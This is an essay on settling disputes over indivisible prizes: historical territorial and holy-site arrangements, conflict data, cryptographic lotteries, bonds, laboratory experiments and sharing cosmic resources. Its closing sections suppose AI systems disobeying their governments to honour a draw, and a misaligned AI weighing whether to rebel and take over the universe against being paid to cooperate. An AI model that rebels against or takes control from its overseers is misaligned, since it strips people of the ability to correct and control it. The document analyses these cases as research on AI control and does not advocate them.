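Two states may want the same territory for different reasons. Svalbard, a group of Arctic islands with coal deposits, belonged to no country at the start of the twentieth century. Diplomats drew up plans for Norway, Sweden and Russia to administer it jointly, but the First World War ended them. A 1920 treaty gave Norway sovereignty instead. In return, citizens of every country that joined the treaty could fish, hunt, mine and trade there on equal terms. Norway could collect only enough tax to run the islands, and nobody could fortify them or use them for war.

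The Soviet Union joined the Svalbard Treaty in 1935 and mined coal there throughout the Cold War, on the territory of Norway, a NATO member. The treaty's ban on military use was less effective, and German warships shelled the settlements in 1943 although Germany was a party. The parties have since disagreed about resources that the negotiators of 1920 hadn't considered. In 2023 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the right of equal access does not extend to snow crabs on the continental shelf outside the islands' territorial waters. People who divide up the uses of a thing have to guess what those uses will be, and the owner usually benefits from any they leave out.

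The dispute over Åland, a group of islands between Finland and Sweden, was more about people than resources. The islanders spoke Swedish and asked to join Sweden when Finland became independent in 1917. In 1921 the League of Nations decided that Finland would keep the islands but had to protect the Swedish language, allow local self-government and limit land purchases by outsiders. Ten states signed a convention requiring the islands to stay unfortified and neutral. Sweden did not get the islands but got much of what it wanted them for, including some assurance that nobody would build a fortress close to Stockholm. Finland sent troops to Åland during the Second World War but withdrew them afterwards. The arrangement is still in place, decades after the League, its original enforcer, dissolved in 1946.

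### Sharing holy places

The Christian communities at the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem have divided almost everything except the title. Six communities have rights there, and the Greek Orthodox, the Roman Catholics and the Armenians hold most of them. Ottoman decrees of 1757 and 1852 froze each community's possessions and hours of worship under what is known as the Status Quo. Two Muslim families look after the key and the door. The Ottomans, the British, the Jordanians and the Israelis have in turn enforced these rules, and none belonged to any of the competing churches.

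The Status Quo has been stable partly because it makes change so difficult. By custom, a community that cleans or repairs something asserts a claim to it, so each community watches what the others clean. A ladder has stood under a window above the entrance since the eighteenth century because nobody has a clear right to remove it. The shrine around the tomb needed repairs for decades, but the three main churches began restoring it together only in 2016, the year after Israeli police briefly closed it as unsafe. Monks still fight occasionally, as Copts and Ethiopians did in 2002 after a monk moved his chair. These fights have stayed small under a ruler able to stop them. But in the 1850s, when France backed the Catholics and Russia the Orthodox, quarrels over the holy places helped start the Crimean War.

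Jews and Muslims share a shrine in Hebron where both believe Abraham is buried. In 1994 a Jewish settler shot dead 29 Muslims praying there. An Israeli commission then recommended separating the two communities, and the army divided the building into a Jewish and a Muslim section with separate entrances. Each community has the whole building to itself on ten days a year. The division lasted into the 2020s, but soldiers from one of the two sides enforce it, so it is weak evidence that the parties themselves would accept such a deal.

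*Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* argues that sacred land is not inherently impossible to divide. It points out that most territorial disputes do not involve sacred land, but accepts that those that do have been especially destructive. People in both Jerusalem and Hebron found a way to divide the use of a sacred building. Persuading them that the division was legitimate was harder, and this difficulty proved decisive in Ayodhya.

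### One site made whole, another divided

Hindus and Muslims both claimed a site in the Indian city of Ayodhya, where a mosque stood on what many Hindus believe is the birthplace of the god Ram. In 1992 a Hindu crowd demolished the mosque, and about 2,000 people died in the riots that followed. In 2010 the Allahabad High Court divided the 2.77-acre site into three equal parts, two for Hindu parties and one for a Muslim board. None of the parties had asked for a division, and both sides appealed. In 2019 the Supreme Court gave the entire site to the Hindu side for a temple and ordered the authorities to provide five acres elsewhere for a mosque. The court held that dividing the land would not serve either side's interests or bring lasting peace.

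Courts are badly placed to invent a compromise when the parties want them to decide who is right. According to the Carter Center's *Solving Territorial Conflicts*, international tribunals usually concentrate on the legal merits but sometimes weigh fairness too, for example when the parties ask them to. The Brčko arbitrators had a mandate to consider fairness as well as law, so they could create a district that belonged to both sides. They also had foreign troops in the country and a supervisor in Brčko to support their decision. The High Court in the Ayodhya case had only its judgment, which the Supreme Court suspended in 2011.

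Denmark and Canada each claimed all of Hans Island for decades before agreeing to divide it. The island is a bare rock of 1.3 square kilometres between Greenland and Canada, and when the two countries agreed on a sea border in 1973, they left a gap in the line where it lay. In 2022, as part of a wider agreement on their maritime boundaries, they drew a border across the island, roughly along a natural ridge. The island itself had not changed, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine was under way, and both governments wanted to show that states could settle a border by negotiation. Setting that example mattered more to them than winning the whole island.

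### Are symbolic claims harder to settle?

Hensel and Mitchell (2005), in *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, studied 191 disputes in the Americas and Western Europe between 1816 and 2001 in which one state claimed territory that another held. They expected disputes over territory with high symbolic value to be more violent and harder to settle peacefully.

Their data come from the Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) project, which scores the value of each territory to both states. *The ICOW Territorial Claims Data Set* describes three tangible indicators (resources, a strategic location and a permanent population) and three symbolic ones. The symbolic indicators are whether a state claims the land as part of its homeland, whether it has ethnic, religious or similar ties with the residents, and whether it has governed the land in the past two centuries. Each indicator can add one point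 per state, so symbolic value runs from 0 to 6 and total value from 0 to 12.

As Hensel and Mitchell predicted, claims with high symbolic value were significantly more likely to lead to armed disputes and wars. Contrary to their prediction, states were also much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over these claims. This is likely because governments make more use of both force and negotiation when they care more about a claim. Across the 191 claims, the ICOW Project counts 205 militarised disputes and 1,004 peaceful attempts at settlement in 6,052 years of contention. On average, each claim led to a militarised dispute about every 30 years and a peaceful attempt about every six.

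Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay's *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001* extends the data to 843 claims worldwide. The most valuable territories were about three times as likely as the least valuable to lead to a militarised dispute, and more than five times as likely to lead to deaths.

| Total value of the territory | Claims | Militarised | Caused deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
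| High (8 to 12) | 402 | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| Moderate (5 to 7) | 356 | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| Low (1 to 4) | 85 | 17.7% | 7.1% |

These scores count oilfields and harbours as well as homelands, so the table shows that important territory is dangerous but doesn't show whether symbolic territory is. The trend over time gives some reason to doubt a simple link between symbolic value and deaths. Average symbolic value rose from 2.92 for claims that began in the nineteenth century to 4.20 for those that began after 1989. Over the same period, the share of claims that caused deaths rose from 22.9 per cent to a peak of 32.8 per cent in the era of the world wars, then fell to 13.3 per cent. But the newest claims had at most twelve years in which to cause deaths.

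Force also settled more of these disputes than official records show. Of the 736 claims that had ended by 2001, states officially settled 34.4 per cent through bilateral negotiation and 9.2 per cent by conquest. When Frederick and colleagues count as conquests the treaties that merely confirmed a battlefield result, the shares become 28.9 per cent for negotiation and 25.1 per cent for conquest.

None of the indicators measures whether a state would have accepted part of the territory. A government can call a province its homeland and still agree to a border through it. One of the symbolic indicators, past control by the state that currently holds the land, is present in 96.7 per cent of cases. Hensel and Mitchell's results are therefore evidence about things people often call indivisible. They make it hard to believe that symbolic value alone rules out a deal.

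### What helps an arrangement last

No single condition is present in every arrangement that lasted.

| Arrangement | Outside enforcer | Military value of the stake | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra | King of Aragon at first | Low, with limits on levies and castles | Lasted, in changed form |
| New Hebrides | None | Mostly low | Independence after 74 years |
| Brčko | Tribunal, supervisor and foreign troops | High | Lasted |
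| Pheasant Island | None | None | Lasted |
| Israel, 1984 | None | Not territorial | Handover on time |
| Israel, 2020 | None | Not territorial | Collapsed before the handover |
| Svalbard | None | Some, with a ban on military use | Lasted, apart from wartime |
| Åland | League of Nations at first | High, with a ban on fortification | Lasted, apart from wartime |
| Holy Sepulchre | Each ruler of Jerusalem | None | Lasted |
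| Ayodhya, 2010 | Indian courts | None | Overturned in 2019 |

Outside enforcement seems to matter most when the stake is valuable and the parties have recently been at war. In other cases, states often keep their agreements without it. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Claims, treaties, and resolution of territorial disputes* describes a study by Kenneth Schultz and Jennifer Jones of 141 pairs of states that had come into armed conflict over territory. Of these, 94 made at least one legal commitment to resolve the dispute, and two thirds of the treaties were never followed by further armed conflict over the same land. A binding agreement was associated with about a 70 per cent lower probability of such conflict. Some of that difference probably arises because states that already intend to stop fighting are more likely to sign.

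Repeated dealings give each side something to lose outside the dispute. Britain and France had an alliance to protect, and Peres needed his coalition partners again after 1986. The two men in the Israeli case of 2020 also expected to meet again in politics, but their agreement still collapsed. The prospect of future dealings does little to restrain someone who expects to lose nearly everything by keeping his word today.

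Low military value also helps, because a party that gives up Pheasant Island for six months is no weaker when its next turn comes. Where a territory did have military value, the parties could sometimes remove it by agreement, as they did with Andorran soldiers and fortifications on Åland. Such agreements may be the most transferable of the historical devices, because they make a concession safe without requiring anyone to value the stake less.

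### Why the survivors may mislead

People remember Andorra's joint rule because it survived. Austria and Prussia took joint possession of Schleswig and Holstein after defeating Denmark in 1864. They divided the administration in 1865, quarrelled about it, and were at war by the summer of 1866, after which Prussia annexed both duchies. Nobody has a full list of the occasions on which rivals considered joint rule and fought instead, so the success rate of the cases above means little. Many of the arrangements that survived also involved stakes that neither side would have sacrificed much to win, unlike control of the future.

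A prime minister who takes turns in office with a rival can delay an election or exploit a gap in a coalition agreement, but usually cannot permanently prevent the next handover. Suppose instead that holding the prize makes a side stronger. Let a be A's chance of winning a war that starts while A holds the prize, and b be B's chance of winning one that starts while B holds it. If turns are very short, A will cooperate only if its share of the time is more than a(1 − d), and B only if its share is more than b(1 − d). The shares add up to 1, so a rotation that satisfies both exists only if (a + b)(1 − d) is less than 1.

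The same condition applied to overconfident rivals, except that here neither side is mistaken. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rotation can survive when holding the prize raises A's chance of winning to 0.65 and B's to 0.45. If each would have a 0.9 chance during its own turn, no schedule works. A party with a decisive strategic advantage might win with very little destruction, in which case d is close to zero and even a small benefit from holding the prize is enough to end the rotation. The two sides could respond as the lords of Andorra did, by barring the holder from using anything that would strengthen it against the other. They would then be taking turns at an office with limited powers, and would still have to decide who controlled the rest.

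## Can a lottery take the place of a fight?

Rivals cannot take turns with a prize if the first to hold it could keep it. They might instead hold a single draw for it. Powell proved that both would gain from a draw with the same odds as a war, provided the loser accepted the result. Cryptographers know how to run a draw between people who distrust each other. Agreeing on the odds beforehand is harder, and making the loser give up the prize afterwards is harder still.

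### A draw that neither side can rig

To settle a dispute by lottery, the rivals agree on the odds, choose a source of randomness, make the draw and give the prize to the winner. In the running example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, so both prefer the lottery to war if it gives A a chance between 0.48 and 0.68. Suppose they agree on 0.6.

Neither system would trust a coin that the other supplied. They can get round this with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It hides a number until the party that chose it reveals it, and it prevents that party from changing the number. *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions* (2026) gives the steps for a fair coin flip. One party commits to a random 0 or 1, the other announces a 0 or 1, and the first then reveals its number. The result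 depends on whether the two numbers match.

For uneven odds, such as a 60% chance for A, A could seal a number from 0 to 99 and B could announce another. They add the two, subtract 100 if the total is 100 or more, and A wins if the result is below 60. As long as one of them picks at random, every result is equally likely, so neither has to trust the other's choice. The seal must also be secure, but most ways of sealing a number rely on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve quickly, and a side with secretly better methods might read the other's number.

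A can also cheat by refusing to open the envelope. It hears B's number first, so it knows the result before B does and can break off if it has lost. *RANDGENER* (2023) calls this a last-revealer attack. *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri, 2021) describes Cleve's proof that no exchange of messages can fully prevent such cheating if the honest party must end up with a result whatever the other does. In a procedure with r rounds, a cheat can always shift the odds by an amount roughly proportional to 1/r. Two rivals can more simply agree that anyone who refuses to open loses, so that quitting never helps the quitter. But A could then lose the prize because of a broken cable, so it would want to leave a spare key with a witness.

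The rivals could also use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at intervals. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Colorado that no single organisation controls. A government laboratory measures pairs of entangled photons at two stations 110 metres apart, a university processes the measurements, and a separate service supplies another random input. Each of the three records its steps in a chain of data linked to the others' chains, so altering a record later would create a mismatch. The beacon worked on 7,434 of 7,454 attempts in its first 40 days. Its users still have to trust the recording equipment.

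That trust becomes harder to justify as the prize grows. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, study beacons that derive each number from a deliberately slow calculation to keep anyone from learning the result early. An attacker with faster hardware still can, and in some designs can also discard results it dislikes. They call a beacon economically secure only if an attack would cost more than its expected gain, and they find that many proposed delays of a few seconds fail this test. If the prize were control of the world, almost no cost would be high enough to deter an attack. The rivals would do better to contribute a number each, because then neither could rig the draw by bribing or hacking someone else.

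### What a bond would have to be worth

After the draw, attacking is still worth 0.32 to B if it loses and 0.48 to A if it loses. More generous odds would not change either figure, because the draw is already over.

A bond is something valuable that a party loses if it breaks the agreement. To make the result hold, A must post a bond worth more than 0.48 and B more than 0.32. Together these come to 0.80, the part of the prize that would survive a war. The less destructive the war, the larger the bonds have to be. If fighting would destroy only a twentieth of the prize, the bonds would have to total 0.95. Losses outside the prize reduce the requirement. If B also expected to lose lives and cities it valued at 0.2 in a war, its bond would only need to be worth just over 0.12.

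These figures assume that a party that breaks the agreement loses its bond even if it wins the war. If the victor can take its bond back, B loses the bond only if it is defeated, which has a probability of 0.6, so it must post more than 0.32 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.53. A has only a 0.4 probability of defeat, so it must post more than 0.48 ÷ 0.4 = 1.2, which is more than the prize is worth. A bond against seizing control of the world would therefore have to be kept where the ruler of the world could not reach it, or be something that the breach itself would destroy.

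Kings once gave their children as hostages to guarantee their promises. In 1526 Francis I of France, a prisoner of the emperor Charles V, won his release by promising to give up Burgundy and leaving two of his sons in Spain as hostages. He repudiated the treaty within months and went back to war. His sons were held for four years, until he paid a ransom, and he kept Burgundy.

### Disarmament, small draws and AI systems

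The rivals could instead remove the loser's ability to fight. Since nobody knows beforehand who will lose, both would have to disarm before the draw. But disarming equally could make B more likely to attack after losing the draw. If each side destroyed half its weapons, A might still have a 0.6 chance of winning a war, but the war might do less damage. If the war destroyed a tenth of the prize rather than a fifth, fighting would be worth 0.36 to B instead of 0.32.

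The loser has to be weak compared with the winner. The rivals could place their forces with a custodian who released all of them to whoever won the draw. Both would have to trust the custodian with all their forces, and inspectors would have to be able to find hidden weapons. Confirming that no weapons are hidden anywhere is harder than confirming that a bond is held in a known place. The rivals would not have to disarm completely if fighting would destroy things other than the prize. If resisting would destroy lives and cities that B values at 0.08, B would give up once its chance of winning fell below 0.1.

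The loser of a lottery may resist even if it is certain to be defeated, as long as it holds the prize when the draw takes place. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) gives the example of the Tamil Tigers, who governed their own territory for more than two decades before losing the Sri Lankan civil war. Suppose that B holds the prize, values each year 5 per cent less than the one before, and could hold out for five years before certain defeat, with the fighting using up a tenth of what the prize yields. Resisting is then worth about 20 per cent of what B would gain by keeping the prize forever without a fight. The custodian should therefore take charge of the prize as well as the weapons before the draw.

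Many small draws would be safer than one large one. Suppose the prize consists of 100 equally valuable, indivisible items, and A has a 0.58 chance of winning each. B can expect to win about 42. Losing one draw gives B little reason to fight, because attacking would risk the items it has already won and its chances in the remaining draws. B would want to attack only if the items it had won plus those it could still expect to win fell below 32, and A only if its own total fell below 48. One of them would reach that point in fewer than one case in ten with 100 items, and practically never with 1,000.

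If the rivals drew lots for one item at a time, they would only need to check that each item had been handed over before drawing for the next. But this works only if the prize can be divided and the pieces do not make their owner stronger. Star systems might be divisible, but a single decision about who will command the world's most powerful AI system is not.

The remaining possibility is to have AI systems honour the result, using Clifton and colleagues' proposal for successors built to carry out a treaty. Each side would put its forces under such a system before the draw, and the loser's system would then stand down. This avoids the need for a bond as large as the prize, but it is the hardest option to verify. Each side would have to confirm that the other's system would stand down in a situation that had never arisen, and that no other system or human commander could take the forces back.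 The loser's system would also have to disobey its own government when that government most wanted to fight, and developers usually try to prevent that kind of disobedience.

| Remedy | What the rivals must verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | That each bond exists and its owner cannot recover it | May have to be worth nearly as much as the prize, or more |
| Disarming before the draw | That neither side has hidden forces | The custodian could keep everything |
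| Many small draws | That each item has changed hands | The prize must come in pieces that do not add to power |
| AI systems that honour the result | What the systems will do after losing, and that nobody can override them | An undetected flaw could decide everything |

### What people do in the laboratory

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, tested whether people would accept a coin toss in place of a contest. They paired 180 students at an American university to compete for an indivisible prize of 100 francs, an experimental currency. In the contest, both players spent francs to raise their chances of winning, and neither got them back. Each franc the stronger player spent counted for 1.5 or 4 times as much as a franc spent by the weaker player. In half of the sessions, the pair could first agree to toss a fair coin instead, and the computer enforced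 the result. If either player refused, they played the contest.

If both players spent optimally, a player with the 1.5 to 1 advantage would gain 36 francs on average from a contest. The coin flip was worth 50, so that player should always have agreed to it. A player with the 4 to 1 advantage would gain 64 from a contest and should always have refused the flip. The weaker player did better with the flip in both cases.

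Pairs of similar strength avoided a contest 60 per cent of the time, and very unequal pairs 37 per cent of the time. The coin prevented fewer fights than predicted between similar players and more than predicted between unequal ones. With the coin, similar pairs had 69 per cent more left after their spending than without it, and unequal pairs had 39 per cent more. Weaker players nearly always wanted the coin, and when there was a fight, the stronger player had usually started it. In the unequal pairs, the stronger players refused the coin more often as the rounds went on. Their earlier acceptance may have been partly a mistake that they learned to correct, since a wrong choice cost them only 14 francs on average.

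Herbst, Konrad and Morath also found that bargaining before a contest worked best when power was balanced. This counts against a draw between a leading AI developer and a much weaker rival, but the students could use only a fair coin. On the same figures, a player with the 4 to 1 advantage would gain from any coin that gave it more than a 64 per cent chance of winning, and its opponent would gain from any coin that gave it more than a 4 per cent chance, so a coin weighted 80 to 20 in the stronger player's favour would have suited both.

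The computer also removed the main difficulty by enforcing the toss. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment without that enforcement. In it, 198 students played in equally matched pairs, and the loser of the toss could ignore the result and fight. Fighting was worth 25 francs on average and accepting was worth nothing, so a loser interested only in that round's money should always have fought, but most did not.

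| How the pair came to toss the coin | Pairs that tossed it | Losers who accepted | Rounds without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had no choice | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Both chose to, at no cost | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Both chose to and paid 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Players had already lost the fee when they saw the result, so it was not a bond. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues think it worked mainly as a signal, since people who planned to ignore a bad result had little reason to pay. The fee made players who tossed the coin more likely to accept the result, but it deterred most pairs from tossing it, so the total number of fights rose.

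The losers had another reason to accept the toss, since each pair stayed together for 30 rounds. A loser who fought gained 25 francs at once, but if their partner then stopped respecting the coin, they lost about 25 in every later round, because a toss that both respected was worth 50 and a fight only 25. Accepting therefore earned more as long as at least two more rounds remained. The analysis excluded the final round because behaviour changed near the end. The experiment in effect tested many small draws, for prizes worth a dollar each. A single draw for control of the future would have no later rounds, so we can infer little from the 58 per cent who accepted in the laboratory about how often a loser would accept then.

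### Agreeing on the odds

Everyone in these experiments knew how strong both players were. Real rivals would have to work out the odds from private estimates. In the earlier model, rivals can disagree somewhat and still find a lottery that suits both. But each also has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

This leads to what Powell calls a risk-return trade-off. Suppose B does not know whether A has a 0.6 or a 0.8 chance of winning a war. The weaker type of A would accept a draw that gave it just over a 0.48 chance of the prize, and the stronger type would want 0.64. If B offers 0.64, both types accept and B has a 0.36 chance. If B makes the lower offer, the weaker type accepts and B has about a 0.52 chance, but the stronger type goes to war, which is worth 0.16 to B. When B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that A is weak, the lower offer is worth about 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.376.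 This is slightly more than 0.36, so B makes the lower offer and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war.

B could avoid this risk if it could see A's true strength. Joint tests or simulated battles might reveal that strength, but they would also reveal weaknesses that B could exploit if the draw fell through. A fair coin removes the need to agree on strength, but only some rivals would accept one. In the running example, A would refuse a fair coin if its chance of winning a fight were above 0.625.

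Odds based on strength also give both sides a reason to build more weapons. In the equal-strength contest that Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues used, the best strategy was for each player to spend 25 francs, which together made up half the value of the prize. If two rivals replaced this contest with a draw but set the odds by how much each had spent on arms, the best amount would still be 25 francs each, and the draw would waste as much as the fight. In laboratory experiments, people tend to spend even more than the best strategy calls for. In Clarke and Sopher's *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (2017), people divided their resources between production and protection, with a winner-take-all contest if bargaining failed, and most invested too much in preparing for the contest.

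The rivals could remove this incentive by basing the odds on their strength at some past date. They would also have to stop building weapons until the draw, because a side that grew stronger in the meantime could demand new odds or attack. For AI developers, these terms might mean counting each other's chips and monitoring large training runs. Agreeing early would help, because there would be less to count and neither side would yet have a large lead to protect.

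### Why one loser accepted the draw and another did not

In January 2018 Virginia drew lots to settle a tied election that affected control of a legislative chamber. Shelly Simonds, a Democrat, and David Yancey, a Republican, had each received 11,608 votes for a seat in the House of Delegates. Simonds had won a recount by one vote, but the next day three judges counted one more ballot for Yancey, on which the voter had marked both names and drawn a line through Simonds's. Officials put the two names in film canisters, placed them in a ceramic bowl and drew Yancey's. His win gave Republicans a 51 to 49 majority, while a win for Simonds would have left the chamber tied.

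Neither candidate had committed to the result. The Christian Science Monitor's *Republican wins drawing in Virginia to decide political majority of House* reports that Simonds proposed the day before that both accept the draw as final, and Yancey refused. After losing, Simonds said that all options were open. Six days later she conceded because, as WTVR's *Yancey seated as Simonds concedes tied Virginia House race* (2018) quotes her, "I do not see any legal pathways forward". A long dispute would not have helped her party either, because with the seat empty Republicans would have had a majority of 50 to 49, enough to elect the speaker. She also had another chance soon, and she beat Yancey in 2019.

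A similar draw in Mississippi failed to settle an election. Bo Eaton, a Democrat, and Mark Tullos, a Republican, tied at 4,589 votes each in November 2015, and Eaton drew the long straw. But Tullos had already asked the state House of Representatives to seat him whatever the draw's result, according to the Associated Press' *After Getting the Short Straw, Tullos Appeals Loss to the Miss. House*. Republicans controlled the House, and the seat would give them a three-fifths supermajority. In January a House committee decided that officials had wrongly counted five ballots, and the Associated Press (2016) reported that members voted 67 to 49 to seat Tullos. Only one Democrat voted for him.

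Both states required a draw by law, and both losers had doubts about the count. Tullos could appeal to a body that his own party controlled and that had the final say, but Simonds had no such body. In the model's terms, fighting on was worth a great deal to Tullos and almost nothing to Simonds.

In many other uses of lots, someone outside the contest controls the prize. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields mention that Christie's and Sotheby's once played rock-paper-scissors for the right to sell art worth $17.8 million. The losing auction house could not overturn the result, because the owner of the art chose whom to hire. The three researchers also suggest that Greek city-states used the oracle at Delphi as a kind of random device when they were evenly matched, and stopped using it for politics once Greece was united. That fits their theory, but it is only one interpretation of the oracle's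 purpose.

Roman magistrates drew lots for provinces and military commands, which could bring a man wealth and an army. The system usually worked while the Senate had authority over the magistrates and the losers received other posts. In 88 BC Sulla drew command of a war in the east. His rival Marius got a popular assembly to give him the command instead, and Sulla marched his army on Rome to get it back. The draw had given Sulla an army without taking away anyone's means of fighting.

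### Is it right to decide by lot?

The political theorist Jon Elster argued in *Solomonic Judgements* (1989) that lotteries make sense when reasons cannot settle a choice, or when the effort or harm involved in finding the better option would outweigh the benefit. His examples include custody disputes, where a long court case may hurt the child more than choosing the better parent would help. War over an indivisible prize is similar, because the fight damages what both sides want. Elster also thought people resist lotteries because they dislike admitting that reasons cannot settle the choice.

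Peter Stone, in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), argued that a lottery is valuable because it keeps reasons out of a decision. This is useful when the reasons are likely to be bad, such as bribery or prejudice, or when several people have equally good claims to something that only one can have. It is a disadvantage when there are good reasons. If one rival planned to found a free republic and the other a tyranny, the difference would not affect a draw. But a war in which the tyrant had the same chance of winning would be no better in this respect, so the objection is strongest when there is a third way to decide.

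A fair lottery would also differ from one that keeps the peace. Parties with equal claims should get equal chances, but a strong party will accept a lottery only if its strength gets it better odds. Such a lottery is less destructive than a war but no fairer. It also gives no chance to the billions of people who have no army and would live with the result.

A lottery over the whole future would still leave someone permanently with nothing. Simonds could run again after two years, and over many draws good and bad luck tend to even out, but here there would be only one draw. This affects stability as well as fairness. If B expects the winner to destroy it, accepting defeat is worth −1 to B rather than 0, and fighting is worth 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.28. B then gains 0.72 by attacking, more than twice what it gains when defeat is worth 0.

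The rivals can reduce this danger by reserving something for the loser, if any part of the prize can be separated from the rest. Each unit that the loser would forfeit by rejecting the result reduces the bond it must post by one unit. In the original example, they could guarantee A 0.48 and B 0.32 and draw lots only for the remaining 0.20, which is the amount that fighting would have destroyed. The loser would then have as much as it could expect from a war, so even a small bond would hold it to the result.

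## Do the parties' values make a share of cosmic resources worth accepting?

A party that accepted half of the reachable universe would own about ten billion galaxies. Whether it would risk them for a chance at the other ten billion depends on how much better twenty billion would be by its values. A government that wants its citizens to live long and comfortable lives might get all it needs from a single galaxy. Its values are resource-satiable, meaning that a modest amount of resources almost fully satisfies them. A government that wants as many happy people as possible to exist would value the ten-billionth galaxy as much as the first. Its values are resource-linear, meaning that twice the resources is twice as good at any scale.

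The certainty equivalent of a gamble measures this difference. It is the guaranteed amount that a party values exactly as much as the gamble. Two rivals can agree on a split if their certainty equivalents add up to less than the whole prize, and the amount left over is their joint gain from agreeing.

### One prize and three kinds of values

In Forethought's example of the United States and China, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Forethought values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0. A 50% chance of winning is therefore worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while a guaranteed half of the prize is worth about 3.7.

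A power with a probability p of winning values the gamble at 4p. It would accept half the prize, worth 3.7, as long as its chance of winning is below about 92 per cent. The same is true of its rival, so an even split is acceptable to both when each has between about an 8 and a 92 per cent chance of winning. Outside that range they can still agree on an uneven split. For example, a power with a 99 per cent chance of winning would want about 91 per cent of the prize, and its rival would accept barely more than one unit.

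If the two powers value every unit equally, the gamble is slightly better for each than an even split, so no division can satisfy both unless fighting would destroy something. If fighting destroyed a fifth of the prize, the gamble would be worth 4,000.5 units to each. Together they would gain almost exactly the 2,000 units saved by dividing the prize instead.

A power whose values stop rising at 100 units would accept almost any split. If it values winning at 1 and losing at 0.01, a gamble at even odds is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 50.5 units. Even with a 99 per cent chance of winning, it would prefer a guaranteed 100 units.

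| Values | Sure amount as good as the gamble at even odds | Odds at which both accept half |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 | About 8% to 92% |
| Linear, fighting destroys nothing | 5,000.5 | None |
| Linear, fighting destroys a fifth | 4,000.5 | About 37.5% to 62.5% |
| No value beyond 100 units | 50.5 | Any, short of certainty |

A deal is possible even if only one party is risk-averse and fighting would destroy nothing, but the risk-averse party will have to take less than half. If A's values are linear in resources and B's are logarithmic, then at even odds of winning A needs at least 5,000.5 units to accept a deal and B needs at least 100, so they can agree on any split that gives A between 5,001 and 9,900.

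Logarithmic values also make a larger prize easier to share. If the winner got 10²⁰ units and the loser still got 1, both sides would prefer an even split to fighting as long as each had between about a 1.5 and a 98.5 per cent chance of winning. Sharing becomes harder if the loser keeps more. If losing the original contest left a power with 100 units instead of 1, the smallest guaranteed share it would accept instead of fighting at even odds would rise from 100 units to 1,000.

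### Why the deal has to come early

A risk-averse party agrees to share because it might lose. As it becomes more confident of winning, it has less reason to share, and it has none once it knows that it will win. In Forethought's figures, the joint gain from a deal is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and 879 when that chance is 99 per cent.

Waiting for news that might bring the odds closer to even lowers the expected joint gain. Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance, which makes the joint gain 8,409 units, and news is about to move that chance to 70 or 90 per cent with equal probability. A move to 70 per cent would add 944 units to the joint gain, and a move to 90 per cent would subtract 2,392. Forethought shows that waiting lowers the expected gain whatever the starting odds, because two well-informed parties cannot expect the odds to drift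 in a particular direction, and moves away from even odds reduce the gain more than moves towards them increase it.

A might still want to wait. If A and B always split the joint gain equally, A would get 5,789 units today. After the news it would get either 6,989 or 5,308, and because its values are logarithmic, waiting is worth as much to it as a certain 6,091. B would get 4,211 today, but waiting is worth only 3,759 to it. Waiting is therefore worth about 9,850 units to the two combined, less than the 10,000 they can divide now. B can offer A 6,150 units immediately and keep 3,850, leaving both better off than if they waited.

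This reason for haste doesn't apply to linear parties, because they gain nothing from escaping uncertainty. Agreeing saves them the damage from a fight, which may be the same whatever the odds. A favourite whose values stop at 100 units never needs more than that, but its motive for signing fades as its odds improve. At even odds, a deal raises its chance of getting everything it wants from about 50 per cent to 100 per cent, while at 99 per cent it adds only one percentage point.

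The main objection to early deals is that the parties may not yet know what they value. Someone who thinks one galaxy is plenty may conclude on reflection that a billion galaxies would do a billion times as much good. Forethought compares this with Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth and most people quickly sold theirs for trivial sums. It suggests limiting how much of a future claim anyone can trade away early, perhaps to 10 per cent. Such a limit would protect individuals but rule out most of the benefit of an even split between great powers. Those powers would also have to enforce the deal on whichever of them later became sure it could win.

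### Paying an AI system to cooperate

Developers have some influence over an AI system's values, so they may be able to choose values that make it easy to bargain with. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems so that each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the last. If such a system turned out to be misaligned, humans could pay it not to rebel.

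Suppose a misaligned AI gives itself a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and expects nothing if it fails. It thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will keep a promise to give it a share of the universe for cooperating. If its values were linear in resources, humans would have to promise it more than 98 per cent of the universe, since 0.50 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.98. Nobody would want to make that offer, and the AI would have little reason to believe it.

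Forethought recommends a kind of risk aversion in which wealth of w dollars has the value 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. To an AI with these values, $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and the whole universe is worth 1. If the AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning the universe by rebelling, rebellion is worth 0.50. A promise of $394 is worth very slightly more if the AI is about 51 per cent sure of being paid, so it cooperates. If it discounts future income by 10 per cent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is equivalent to $394. An AI that was 90 per cent sure of being paid would cooperate for about $81.

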